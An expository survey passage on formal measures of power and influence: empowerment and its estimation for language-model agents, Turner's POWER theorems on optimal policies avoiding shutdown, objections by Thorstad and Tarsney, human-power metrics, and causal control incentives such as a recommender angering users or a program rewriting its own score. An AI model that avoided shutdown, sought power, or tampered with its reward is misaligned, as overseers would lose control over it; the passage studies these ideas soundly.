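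Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity over the same period. The sum of the two has an upper limit set by the length of the interaction and the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but cannot control it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns from the light only what it has just done.

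A service whose users always obey is like the mouse in the second room. Its records of what users did would match its own recommendations, so it would learn very little about which roads people prefer. Measures of power usually leave out this drawback of steering.

### Several actors at once

Suppose Ana has two navigation apps and each morning follows one of them at random. If the second app recommends each road equally often, Ana takes the first app's recommended road three times in four, and the first app has 0.19 bits of empowerment. If the second app always recommends the bridge, the first has 0.32 bits, because Ana now always takes the bridge when the first app recommends it. If the two companies agree to send the same recommendation, they fully determine which road she takes and have a joint empowerment of one bit.

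Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general method in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. The method treats each actor's own actions as the signal and the other actors' actions as interference. It finds the best mix of actions for one actor while holding the others fixed, moves on to the next actor, and repeats until no actor can gain by changing only its own mix, which is a Nash equilibrium. To make the calculation manageable, Shah and colleagues assume that small actions have proportionate effects and that noise follows a bell curve.

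Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. Each pendulum had its own motor and a controller that sensed only that pendulum's angle and chose movements to raise its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum swung upright and held the other one down. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant one. When they reprogrammed one controller to raise its partner's empowerment, the partner got upright with a much weaker motor than it otherwise needed.

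In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the usual rule of aligning with neighbours soon made all the agents head the same way, and their average empowerment fell. Agents that sought their own empowerment kept more control over their heading and split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier simulation by Charlesworth and Turner, agents with a similar aim formed a cohesive, aligned flock, but they tried to preserve as many different views of their neighbours as possible. Shah and colleagues point out that what the agents sense can change the result. All these agents were simulated and had empowerment as their goal, so we can learn little from them about companies with other goals.

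### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Language-model agents act by writing text, for example to click on a web page or call a software tool. Counting their different results is difficult because two differently worded pages may describe the same situation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed a method called EELMA for this problem in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. EELMA converts each piece of text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then trains a neural network to tell the observation that came later in a run apart from unrelated observations. If the network does better when it is also given the agent's action, the action carries information about the future, and the size of the improvement gives an estimate of that information in bits.

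EELMA estimates what Song and colleagues call "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. Capacity, by contrast, is the maximum over all the ways the agent could act. An agent that could reach any page on a site but always clicks on the same link would have an effective empowerment close to zero. Song and colleagues also computed the true capacity in some puzzles, and found that the agents' effective empowerment fell further below it as the puzzles became more complex.

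Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of two simple puzzles for which they could calculate empowerment directly: a 5-by-5 grid with boxes in it, and the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, which has 81 configurations. EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculation. When they reworded the descriptions at random, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

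Without an instruction to reason before acting, the model's effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a smaller grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the Tower of Hanoi.

Song and colleagues then ran four models, all since superseded, on a web-browsing test called WebArena. In three of its four domains, the correlation between empowerment and the reward agents earned was between 0.83 and 0.94. In the fourth, shopping, there was no relation. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, although simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited did worse.

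The reward in these comparisons is also higher for agents that finish quickly. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's o3 succeeded slightly more often than GPT-4o (17% against 14%) but needed more steps. Its estimated empowerment was lower, at 0.39 bits against 0.71 for GPT-4o.

Song and colleagues compared three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On airline tasks, estimated empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, the order reversed. All three models succeeded in only 3–7% of retail tasks, and the smaller ones made up a variety of invalid commands. Each invalid command produced its own error message, so the actions predicted the results well without achieving anything.

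Finally, they hid the login details for a shop's administration page and tested whether agents found and used them. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password averaged 0.15 bits, and typing an invalid one averaged −0.11. This is promising for monitoring, because nobody had programmed the estimator to treat passwords as important. But true mutual information cannot be negative, so the approximation error is about as large as the quantities being estimated.

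Song and colleagues' method also does not fully separate causation from correlation. It uses recorded runs in which agents had different goals, but the estimator does not take those goals as input. An agent that has to reach the top right corner will probably step right now and be in that corner later. The step therefore predicts the later position partly because the goal influences both. Salge and colleagues avoid this problem by setting actions independently, which is easy in a maze but would require a new set of experiments for web agents.

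### Differences that don't matter

Empowerment treats every distinguishable result as equally important. An app that can set a user's screen to any of 1,024 colours, and can check which colour is showing, has ten bits of empowerment, while an app that can only decide whether the user gets to hospital has one bit. Song and colleagues similarly note that one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. In their experiments, Qwen2.5 kept a high empowerment score on the Reddit tasks despite doing badly at them, because in 40% of its runs it went to websites outside the test.

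Taking the maximum over action probabilities prevents many actions with the same result from distorting the calculation, as in the 100-action example, but it does not correct for many results with the same value.

Empowerment is usually defended as a drive that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv designed for actors that have no particular task yet. Salge and colleagues point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that they decide this without imagining every occasion on which they might need it. On this view, keeping options open is a rough substitute for being prepared. Salge and colleagues accept that it fails when the goal lies somewhere with few options, because an actor seeking empowerment would never go there.

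Some evidence supports the reply. Jung and colleagues computed empowerment three steps ahead for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid, without telling the program what taxis are for. Empowerment was high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose around a waiting passenger, and around the destination once the passenger was in the car, where a taxi driver would need to go. A controller guided by empowerment also balanced a pole upright without any reward for doing so. But these cases are favourable because the states with more options are also the ones the task requires: picking up a passenger makes new actions available, and letting the pole fall takes actions away.

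The reply is much weaker when measuring a company's power over people. A robot without a task has no better guide than the number of its options, but a regulator usually knows that a trip to hospital matters more than the colour of a screen. The regulator could choose a sensor that records only important results, but most of the judgement would then go into choosing the sensor. It could also score each result by how much it helps with various goals, but it would then need a list of goals and a way to weight them.

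## Option-based power: how well an actor could do at many possible goals

Turner and colleagues use reward functions as the list of goals, and a probability distribution over reward functions as the weights. POWER is the average, over these goals, of how well an actor could do from its current state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the current state, γ is the discount rate and R(s) is the reward for being in *s*. V*(s) is the optimal value, meaning the total discounted reward from *s* onwards under the best policy for R. E is the average over reward functions.

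The average of V*(s) already reflects how well the actor could do at many goals, but Turner and colleagues correct it in two ways. They subtract R(s), because an actor in *s* receives it whatever it does next. They also rescale the remainder, because it varies with the discount rate even when the actor has no control. Suppose Ana lives in a town she can never leave, and the town's reward, averaged over many possible goals, is 0.5 a year. Her average optimal value is 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches 1. The weights on her future rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards. Ana's POWER is then 0.5 at every discount rate.

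### One choice among k permanent outcomes

Suppose Ana can choose among k towns and will stay for good in the one she picks. Each possible goal gives every town an independent reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best policy is to move to the town with the highest reward, M. Her discounted future reward is then M × γ/(1 − γ). The factor at the front of the formula cancels the fraction, so POWER is the average of M.

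M is below some number x only if all k rewards are, which has probability xᵏ. The average of M is therefore

POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

One town gives 0.5, two give 0.67, four give 0.8 and nine give 0.9. Each extra town adds less than the one before. Going from one town to two adds 0.17, while going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.0001.

An option counts for less if the actor cannot keep it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an actor can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but has to come straight back. With a discount rate close to 1, the actor's POWER is about 0.58, between the values for one permanent outcome and for two.

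### Having POWER without having a goal

The goals in the average are hypothetical, so POWER, like performative power, does not depend on what the actor wants. An actor can have a great deal of POWER without having any goal. A navigation service that only tries to predict traffic could still do well at many other goals if it were given them.

However, the calculation assumes that the actor finds the best policy for each goal. Turner and colleagues point out that this gives odd results for a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but nobody knows which. They propose a version for limited actors that replaces the best policy with the best one the actor knows. In their example, an actor could reach any of five permanent outcomes, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, an actor that moves at random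 has a POWER of 0.5. This rises to 0.75 if the actor knows how to reach the three easy outcomes, and to 0.83 if it knows how to reach all five. An actor can therefore gain this kind of POWER by learning about the world, even if the world stays the same.

### How the choice of goals affects the ranking

At a junction, the north road leads to two towns and the south road to one. Ana can settle in any town she reaches. If every town has the same distribution of rewards, her POWER is 0.67 after turning north and 0.5 after turning south. If the southern town instead has the region's only hospital, so that its reward always lies between 0.5 and 1, her POWER after turning south is 0.75, which is higher than in the north. Turner and colleagues note that even a dead end has the highest possible POWER if the goals reward only that state.

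They deal with this by comparing states under every rearrangement of the distribution. If the hospital were in either northern town, POWER would be 0.79 in the north and 0.5 in the south. The north therefore has more POWER for two of the hospital's three possible locations.

### Why optimal policies tend to seek POWER

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. Turner and colleagues use a symmetry argument to prove that, in certain environments, seeking POWER is best under most reward functions.

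Suppose a goal gives the three towns rewards of 3, 2 and 1. In four of the six ways to assign these rewards, the best town is in the north. Whenever the southern town is best, swapping its reward with that of one fixed northern town produces a goal for which turning north is best. This swap pairs each goal that favours the south with a different goal that favours the north, so the goals that favour the south can never be in the majority.

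The argument works whenever the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after the other. Exact copies are hard to find, because each option is a whole pattern of future visits to states. For actors that care only about their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues prove a result that is easier to apply, because it compares only the long-run outcomes an actor could reach. In their Pac-Man example, going left means immediate death and the other directions leave thousands of possible long-run outcomes, so most reward functions make it better not to go left.

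The same reasoning applies to switching off a machine, if the model represents shutdown as a single state that the machine can never leave. Suppose the machine can reach 1,000 permanent outcomes, all with different rewards, and shutdown is one of them. Shutdown is the best outcome in one of every 1,000 rearrangements of those rewards.

"Tend to" refers to this count, which weights every rearrangement equally. It does not estimate how often anyone will build a system with such a reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also assume an optimal policy and a finite, fully observable environment, and accept that real tasks rarely meet these conditions.

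Even under these assumptions, seeking POWER is not always best. In another example from the paper, going north keeps three permanent outcomes available, while going north-east keeps only two of them. POWER is 0.75 to the north and 0.67 to the north-east, but going north-east is better for two thirds of goals because going north would be a detour.

### Do the results apply to trained systems?

Turner and colleagues wanted to clarify whether highly intelligent AI systems would try to gain power over people. They say their results do not prove this, but conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this treats several claims as one. Power may be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity.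 Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

The bank example is a weaker objection to the theorem than to informal arguments. A reward function can include everything an agent values, so Turner and colleagues already count reward functions that heavily penalise robbery. The disagreement is then about how likely a trained system is to have such a reward function.

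Thorstad argues that a system maximises its own reward function, and that rearranged versions of that function don't affect what it does. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that proportion but would hardly make him more likely to commit one, because his genes and upbringing did not assign his values at random.

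Thorstad also shows that a designer could easily change the count by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the system does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions make it best to go there. If systems would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they would not, presumably because they would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. This objection seems right to me about prediction, though it does not affect the mathematics. The count depends on how somebody has divided the world into states, as with the 1,024 screen colours in the case of empowerment.

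Defenders have tried to make the theorem more applicable to real systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that decision-makers are optimal. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule maximises nothing, but five of the six numbers lead to B. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the result does not cover it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the same reasoning to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

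Retargetability is a good reply to the complaint that real systems are not optimal, but it does not answer Thorstad's objection, because the tendency is still defined by counting settings, and designers do not choose settings at random.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals consistent with the rewards a system received in training, and assume that the system learns one of them. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a system that can avoid shutdown in a new situation is likely to do so. For example, if a delivery robot never had the chance to avoid shutdown in training, its training rewards would fit many goals, which would lead to different behavior when the chance came. A counting argument can apply to choices that the training rewards did not settle.

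The conclusion still depends on how training selects among the goals that fit. Thorstad expects systems trained on a very broad range of data to learn fewer badly mistaken goals. He reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer, refused to give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. This is weak evidence, because he asked about an imaginary case and did not observe the model in a real one.

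Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents ignorance about an agent's goals by a random utility function that treats all outcomes alike, and drops the assumption that rewards add up over time. He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing more about its goals.

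Suppose one option gives an agent a sure choice between two outcomes, and another gives it a 50% chance of choosing among ten outcomes and a 50% chance of getting a single outcome with no choice. If each outcome's utility is uniform between 0 and 1, the gamble is better on average, at 0.70 against 0.67. If each outcome instead has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, the sure choice is better, at 0.84 against 0.80.

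This problem disappears when one option offers complete control. An agent that can pick any outcome does at least as well as it could under any alternative, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Even then, an agent's power need not come at people's expense. As Thorstad reports, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. An agent that wanted to benefit people would also seek POWER to do so. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. They have proved that keeping options open is best for most rearranged goals in their models, but predicting catastrophe requires further premises about what training produces and what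 the system would do with its options.

### Individual power: what people could attain

POWER assumes an ideal planner, which most people are not. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a related measure that allows for human limitations. They propose that AI systems should aim to protect and increase the power of the people around them, which would require a way to calculate that power.

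A goal in this measure is a set of states of the world, such as those in which Ana is at the hospital. Her capability for that goal is 1 if she is already there, and 0 if the process has ended without her getting there. Otherwise, it is a discount rate multiplied by her average capability in the next state. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. If the discount rate is 0.9 and she is certain to arrive in two steps, her capability is 0.81. If there is instead a 50% chance that a closed road stops her altogether, and she otherwise arrives in two steps, it is about 0.41.

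The probabilities come from a model of how Ana would behave if she had that goal. The model can include her mistakes, her habits and what she expects other people to do. The AI system follows the same policy whichever goal she has, because her goal is not one of its inputs.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the candidate goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

C_g(s) is the capability for goal *g*, and ζ is an exponent greater than 1. If Ana can attain any of k goals for certain and no others, her individual power I(s) is log₂ k bits. More generally, 2^I(s) is the effective number of goals she can attain. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an earlier form of the measure in the same way.

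Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions. For example, adding an unattainable goal must not change a person's power, and her total power across two unrelated situations must be the sum of her power in each. They also require that reliable capabilities count for more, so the exponent must be greater than 1. Suppose Ana can attain each of two goals with certainty, while Ben can attain each of four goals with probability one half. With an exponent of 1, both would have one bit of power. With an exponent of 2, Ana still has one bit but Ben has none, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

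They suggest 2 as the natural exponent because of a symmetry. If Ana can choose which of k outcomes will happen, she has log₂ k bits. If chance decides, with equal probabilities, she has (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits, which is −log₂ k when ζ is 2. The symmetry makes 2 a reasonable convention but gives little reason to think that it matches what people value. Negative values can arise only if none of the candidate goals is already satisfied, and Heitzig and Potham normally rule them out by requiring every state to satisfy at least one goal.

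Adding options can reduce a person's power because people in the model of behaviour sometimes make mistakes when choosing. Suppose an assistant shows Ana a menu, and she is nine times as likely to pick the item she wants as any one of the others. The table uses an exponent of 2 and ignores delay.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
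| 4 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 1.34 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 1.17 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

Eight items are best, whereas empowerment would keep rising with the length of the menu.

Heitzig and Potham also consider an assistant that does A or B on the orders of a person who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. With a discount rate of 0.99, her capability for each goal is 0.89 if the assistant obeys at once. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever she does not, her capability rises to 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation lowers her capability very slightly, because the extra delay and false alarms outweigh the errors it prevents.

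The goals are hypothetical because Heitzig and Potham think that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably identify them. Each term in the sum is for a different goal that Ana might have. Closing the road to the hospital therefore lowers her power even when she is healthy and wants to go to the beach. If she merely loses interest in the hospital, her power stays the same.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that, unlike POWER, this calculation does not require a probability for each goal. But the way goals are listed then determines how much each option counts, as the probabilities do in POWER. Suppose Ana can get to the hospital and can also sit at any of 100 tables in a café. If each table is a separate goal, she has log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits, and closing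 the road to the hospital reduces this by only about 0.01 bits. If sitting anywhere in the café is a single goal, she has one bit, and closing the road reduces it to zero.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the measure, or be used to manipulate it. They suggest making every state in the model a goal instead of writing a separate list. The result would still depend on how finely the model divides the world into states, so a model that distinguished café tables but not hospital wards would give too much weight to the café.

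## Causal influence: effects, information flow and incentives

All the measures so far depend on claims about what would happen if an actor acted differently. Structural causal models are a standard way to state such claims precisely. Researchers use them to define three quantities that are all called influence: the size of an effect, the flow of information from a cause to its effect, and an agent's incentive to control something.

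### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has four parts, according to the definition that *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Endogenous variables are those the model explains. Exogenous variables stand for everything else and are the source of all the model's randomness. Each endogenous variable has a function that calculates its value from its direct causes and its own exogenous variable. The fourth part is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. No variable can cause itself, even through a chain of other variables.

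Here is a small model of Ana's morning:

- **Rain:** R is 1 on half of all mornings, at random, and 0 on the rest.
- **Forecast:** F = R, so the service forecasts a jam on the bridge whenever it rains.
- **Road:** Ana takes the tunnel (T = 1) if E ≤ 1 + 3F + 4R, and otherwise takes the bridge (T = 0). E is a random whole number from 1 to 10 that stands for everything else on her mind.

The table shows how often she takes the tunnel in each situation, including the two that never occur under the service's current rule.

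| | No jam forecast | Jam forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10% | 40% |
| Wet | 50% | 80% |

Under the intervention do(F = 1), the service forecasts a jam every morning, but it rains as often as before. Without intervention, Ana takes the tunnel on 80% of mornings with a jam forecast and 10% of mornings without one, a difference of 70 percentage points. Under do(F = 1) and do(F = 0), the figures are 60% and 30%, so the forecast accounts for 30 of the 70 points and the rain for the other 40.

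The model also gives potential outcomes for a single morning, because the rain and E keep their values when the forecast changes. On a dry morning with E = 3, Ana takes the bridge if the service forecasts no jam and the tunnel if it forecasts one. On a wet morning with E = 9, she takes the bridge either way.

This precision requires assumptions that data may be unable to confirm. Suppose Ben tosses a coin every morning. In one model, he ignores the forecast and lets the coin choose his road. In another, he follows the forecast on heads and does the opposite on tails. In both models he takes each road half the time, whatever the service forecasts. An experimenter who cannot see the coin therefore cannot tell the models apart, although on any given morning a different forecast would change Ben's road in the second model but not in the first.

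### The size of an effect

The average causal effect is the simplest measure of influence in these models. For a cause and an outcome that are each either 0 or 1, it is

ACE = P(T = 1 | do(F = 1)) − P(T = 1 | do(F = 0))

which is 0.3 for Ana. If the outcome is a quantity such as minutes of driving, the effect is the difference between the two averages. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, point out that this misses any change that leaves the average alone. A forecast that made half of all drivers ten minutes early and the other half ten minutes late would have an average effect of zero.

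Performative power also measures the size of an effect. Hardt and colleagues note that the quantity inside their supremum generalises an average treatment effect, the statistical term for an average causal effect. P is therefore a worst-case average treatment effect over a set of interventions. These interventions are usually "soft", which means they replace the rule for a variable with another rule instead of a constant. For example, a service that deploys a new forecasting model still responds to the weather, but in a different way.

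For Ana alone, with the current rule F = R as the reference action, the alternatives score as follows:

| New rule | Change in tunnel trips, dry mornings | Change in tunnel trips, wet mornings | Ordinary average effect | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecast a jam | +0.3 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Never forecast a jam | 0 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Forecast a jam only when dry | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |

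P is 0.30, given by the rule whose ordinary average effect is zero. Ana would still use the tunnel on 45% of mornings, but on different ones. As with the drivers who swapped roads, the opposite changes cancel out in the ordinary average but not in P.

### Information flow

An average causal effect compares two settings of the cause, and it doesn't matter how often either one occurs. The frequency matters a great deal for information flow, which Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define as

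I(X → Y) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′)) ]

The numerator is the probability of an outcome when someone sets the cause to *x*. The denominator is this probability averaged over all values of the cause. The formula gives the mutual information between X and Y when someone sets X, using each value as often as it normally occurs.

Suppose Ana always goes where the service sends her. The table shows how the measures change as the service recommends the tunnel less often.

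| Mornings with a tunnel recommendation | Average causal effect | Information flow (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the service recommends the bridge every day, so the information flow is zero even though the service could put Ana on either road. Channel capacity, which is used to define empowerment, is still one bit.

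Ay and Polani prove that the flow is zero whenever setting the cause makes no difference to the outcome. They also state the converse, on the condition that every value of any variables held fixed has positive probability. The last row of the table shows that this condition is not enough, because every value of the cause must also have positive probability.

Janzing and colleagues say that mutual information measures a cause's factual influence and channel capacity measures its potential influence. They prefer the factual measure, partly because nobody can estimate the effect of a rare input well from sparse data. That choice is sensible for explaining existing data, but a regulator may be worried about a recommendation that a service has never made.

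Information flow can also miss influence that a system is already exercising. If Ana would take the tunnel without a recommendation, a service that sends her over the bridge every day has changed every one of her trips. The information flow is zero because it measures how much her route varies in response to variation in the recommendation, and the recommendation never varies. Measuring the change requires comparing these trips with her trips on mornings when she gets no recommendation.

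Information flow is more useful for separating causes from coincidences than transfer entropy, which measures how much one series helps to predict another beyond what the other's own past values do. Ay and Polani describe two variables that always have opposite values, 0 and 1, and swap them at every step. In one version each variable copies the other's last value, and in the other each flips its own. Both versions produce the same observed sequence, and transfer entropy is zero in both. Information flow is one bit when the variables copy each other and zero when they don't.

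Janzing and colleagues make the same criticism of directed information, which closed-loop versions of empowerment use. The criticism is weaker when applied to empowerment, because empowerment takes a maximum over ways of acting, including random ones that nobody could predict from the past.

Holding a variable fixed can increase information flow, as in this example adapted from Ay and Polani. A service tosses a coin and sends the result to Ana's phone and her dashboard, and she takes the tunnel only if the two disagree. They never disagree, so no information flows from the coin to her choice of road. If someone sets the dashboard to one result by hand, the coin determines whether the two disagree and therefore which road she takes, so the flow is one bit.

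### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of an arrow in a causal diagram by what would happen if somebody cut it. They imagine the arrow as a wire. After the cut, the receiving end gets a random value of X, drawn with the usual frequencies but unrelated to anything else. If Z stands for the other direct causes of Y, the strength of the arrow is

C(X → Y) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ [ p(y | x, z) / Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | x′, z) ]

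This is the relative entropy between the system's behaviour before and after the cut. Relative entropy is a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution is from another. The paper's example is a vaccine that older people request more often but that works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection would mean giving out the same number of doses at random.

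Cutting the arrow from the forecast to Ana's choice of road means showing her the forecast from some other morning. She would then take the tunnel on 25% of dry mornings instead of 10%, and on 65% of wet mornings instead of 80%. The table compares the arrow's strength with other measures of the same influence.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between forecast and road | 0.40 |
| The same, for mornings with known weather | 0 |
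| Information flow from forecast to road | 0.07 |
| The same, with someone fixing the weather | 0 |
| Causal strength of the arrow | 0.09 |

The first figure is too high because it includes the effect of the rain. The two figures are zero because once we know the weather, we know the forecast, so the forecast adds no information. Janzing and colleagues object to information flow on this basis. When one cause almost copies another, holding the second fixed makes the first seem powerless.

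Leaving the second cause free does not always help. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins lands heads. Turning over either coin would always change the outcome, but setting one coin leaves the outcome at fifty-fifty. Each coin's average causal effect and information flow are therefore zero, but its causal strength is one bit. Janzing and colleagues derive their criticisms from five conditions they consider natural, though they do not claim that every reasonable measure must meet them.

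Causal strength, like information flow, fails to detect the influence of a system that never varies. If the service recommends the bridge every day, cutting the arrow and feeding in a typical recommendation gives Ana the same message as before, so the strength is zero.

### Intervention incentives and control incentives

None of these quantities involves a goal. To describe incentives, researchers add decision variables and utility variables to the model. A decision variable has no function until an agent chooses a policy for it, and the arrows into it show what the agent knows when it decides. Utility variables are numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximize. The resulting graph is called a causal influence diagram. Adding functions for the non-decision variables and a distribution for the randomness turns it into a structural causal influence model.

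Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined an intervention incentive. An agent has one on a variable X if it could get more utility by choosing the rule for X as well as its own policy:

max over π and g of E[U under policy π, with rule g for X] > max over π of E[U under policy π]

One example is a program that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories its user should eat. Better firmware in the tracker would make the recommendations more accurate, so the program has an intervention incentive on the firmware, even though its recommendations cannot update the firmware.

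*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objects that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could do nothing to cause this. By the same definition, a navigation service that earns money from accurate forecasts could have an incentive to control the rain. The paper replaces the intervention incentive with the control incentive, which counts only what the agent can affect through its own decision.

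An agent has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision *d* where

E[U_{X_d} | situation] ≠ E[U | situation]

On the left side, the agent makes its usual decision, but X takes the value it would have had under *d*. Any difference in utility between the two sides must therefore come from the decision's effect on X. In the chess example, no available move would change whether the opponent resigns, so the two sides are equal and the program has no control incentive on the resignation. If a strong enough attack would make the opponent resign, the two sides could differ.

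Statisticians call this kind of quantity a natural indirect effect. So a control incentive, like P, is a causal effect, but it is an effect on the agent's utility, whereas P measures an effect on other people's data.

Anyone with the diagram can check for a possible control incentive without doing any calculations. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows one on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility variable:

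decision → … → X → … → utility

If no path runs from the decision through X to utility, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility, so no choice of functions will create a control incentive. If there is such a path, at least one choice of functions will create the incentive, for example one where every variable on the path copies the one before it. The criterion can therefore rule out a control incentive, but it cannot establish that a particular system has one. The criterion for an intervention incentive is weaker, requiring only a path from X to utility after removing the arrows for information that would not help the agent decide.

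The older concept of an intervention incentive is still useful because diagrams can be wrong. Everitt and colleagues mentioned in 2019 that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. A program could in principle use this to change its own score. A designer who drew the diagram without knowing about the flaw would find an intervention incentive on the scoring code but no control incentive, and could take the intervention incentive as a reason to protect the code.

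### A recommender that earns predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply the control-incentive criterion in 2021 to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns one unit of utility per click. The system has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts it chooses influence those opinions, and both the posts and the influenced opinions affect what the user clicks on:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

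Every variable in the diagram apart from the decision has an intervention incentive, including the user's original opinions, which the system cannot change. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks are on a path from the decision to utility, so only they can have a control incentive. The system might, for example, stir up strong emotions because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

For example, suppose the user starts out calm and stays calm if she sees calm posts, but becomes angry if she sees angry ones. Her clicks per day depend on her mood and on the posts.

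| | Calm posts | Angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Calm user | 5 clicks | 4 clicks |
| Angry user | 3 clicks | 8 clicks |

Suppose a system chooses posts to maximize clicks. Calm posts get 5 clicks and angry posts get 8 because they also change the user's mood, so the optimal policy is to show angry posts. We can test for a control incentive by keeping the angry posts and giving the user the mood she would have had after calm ones. She then clicks 4 times instead of 8, so the system has a control incentive on her mood.

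Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Calm posts now score 5 and angry posts score 4, so the best policy is to show calm posts. The posts can still influence the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the system's utility, so the system no longer has a control incentive on them. It keeps a control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still tries to choose posts that the user would like.

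The new payment rule does not protect every user's opinions. Suppose another user would click on six angry posts a day even when calm. The system shows him angry posts because they earn 6 instead of 5, and he becomes angry. The system has no control incentive on his opinions, but the posts still change them. P is the same under both payment rules because it does not depend on the system's objective.

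The redesign works only if the predictions describe the original user. If the company trains its click model on people who have read months of angry posts, the prediction for angry posts will rise from 4 towards 8, and the system will have an incentive to show them again. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. They suggest training the click model on people who have each seen only one post, or assuming that posts do not affect one another.

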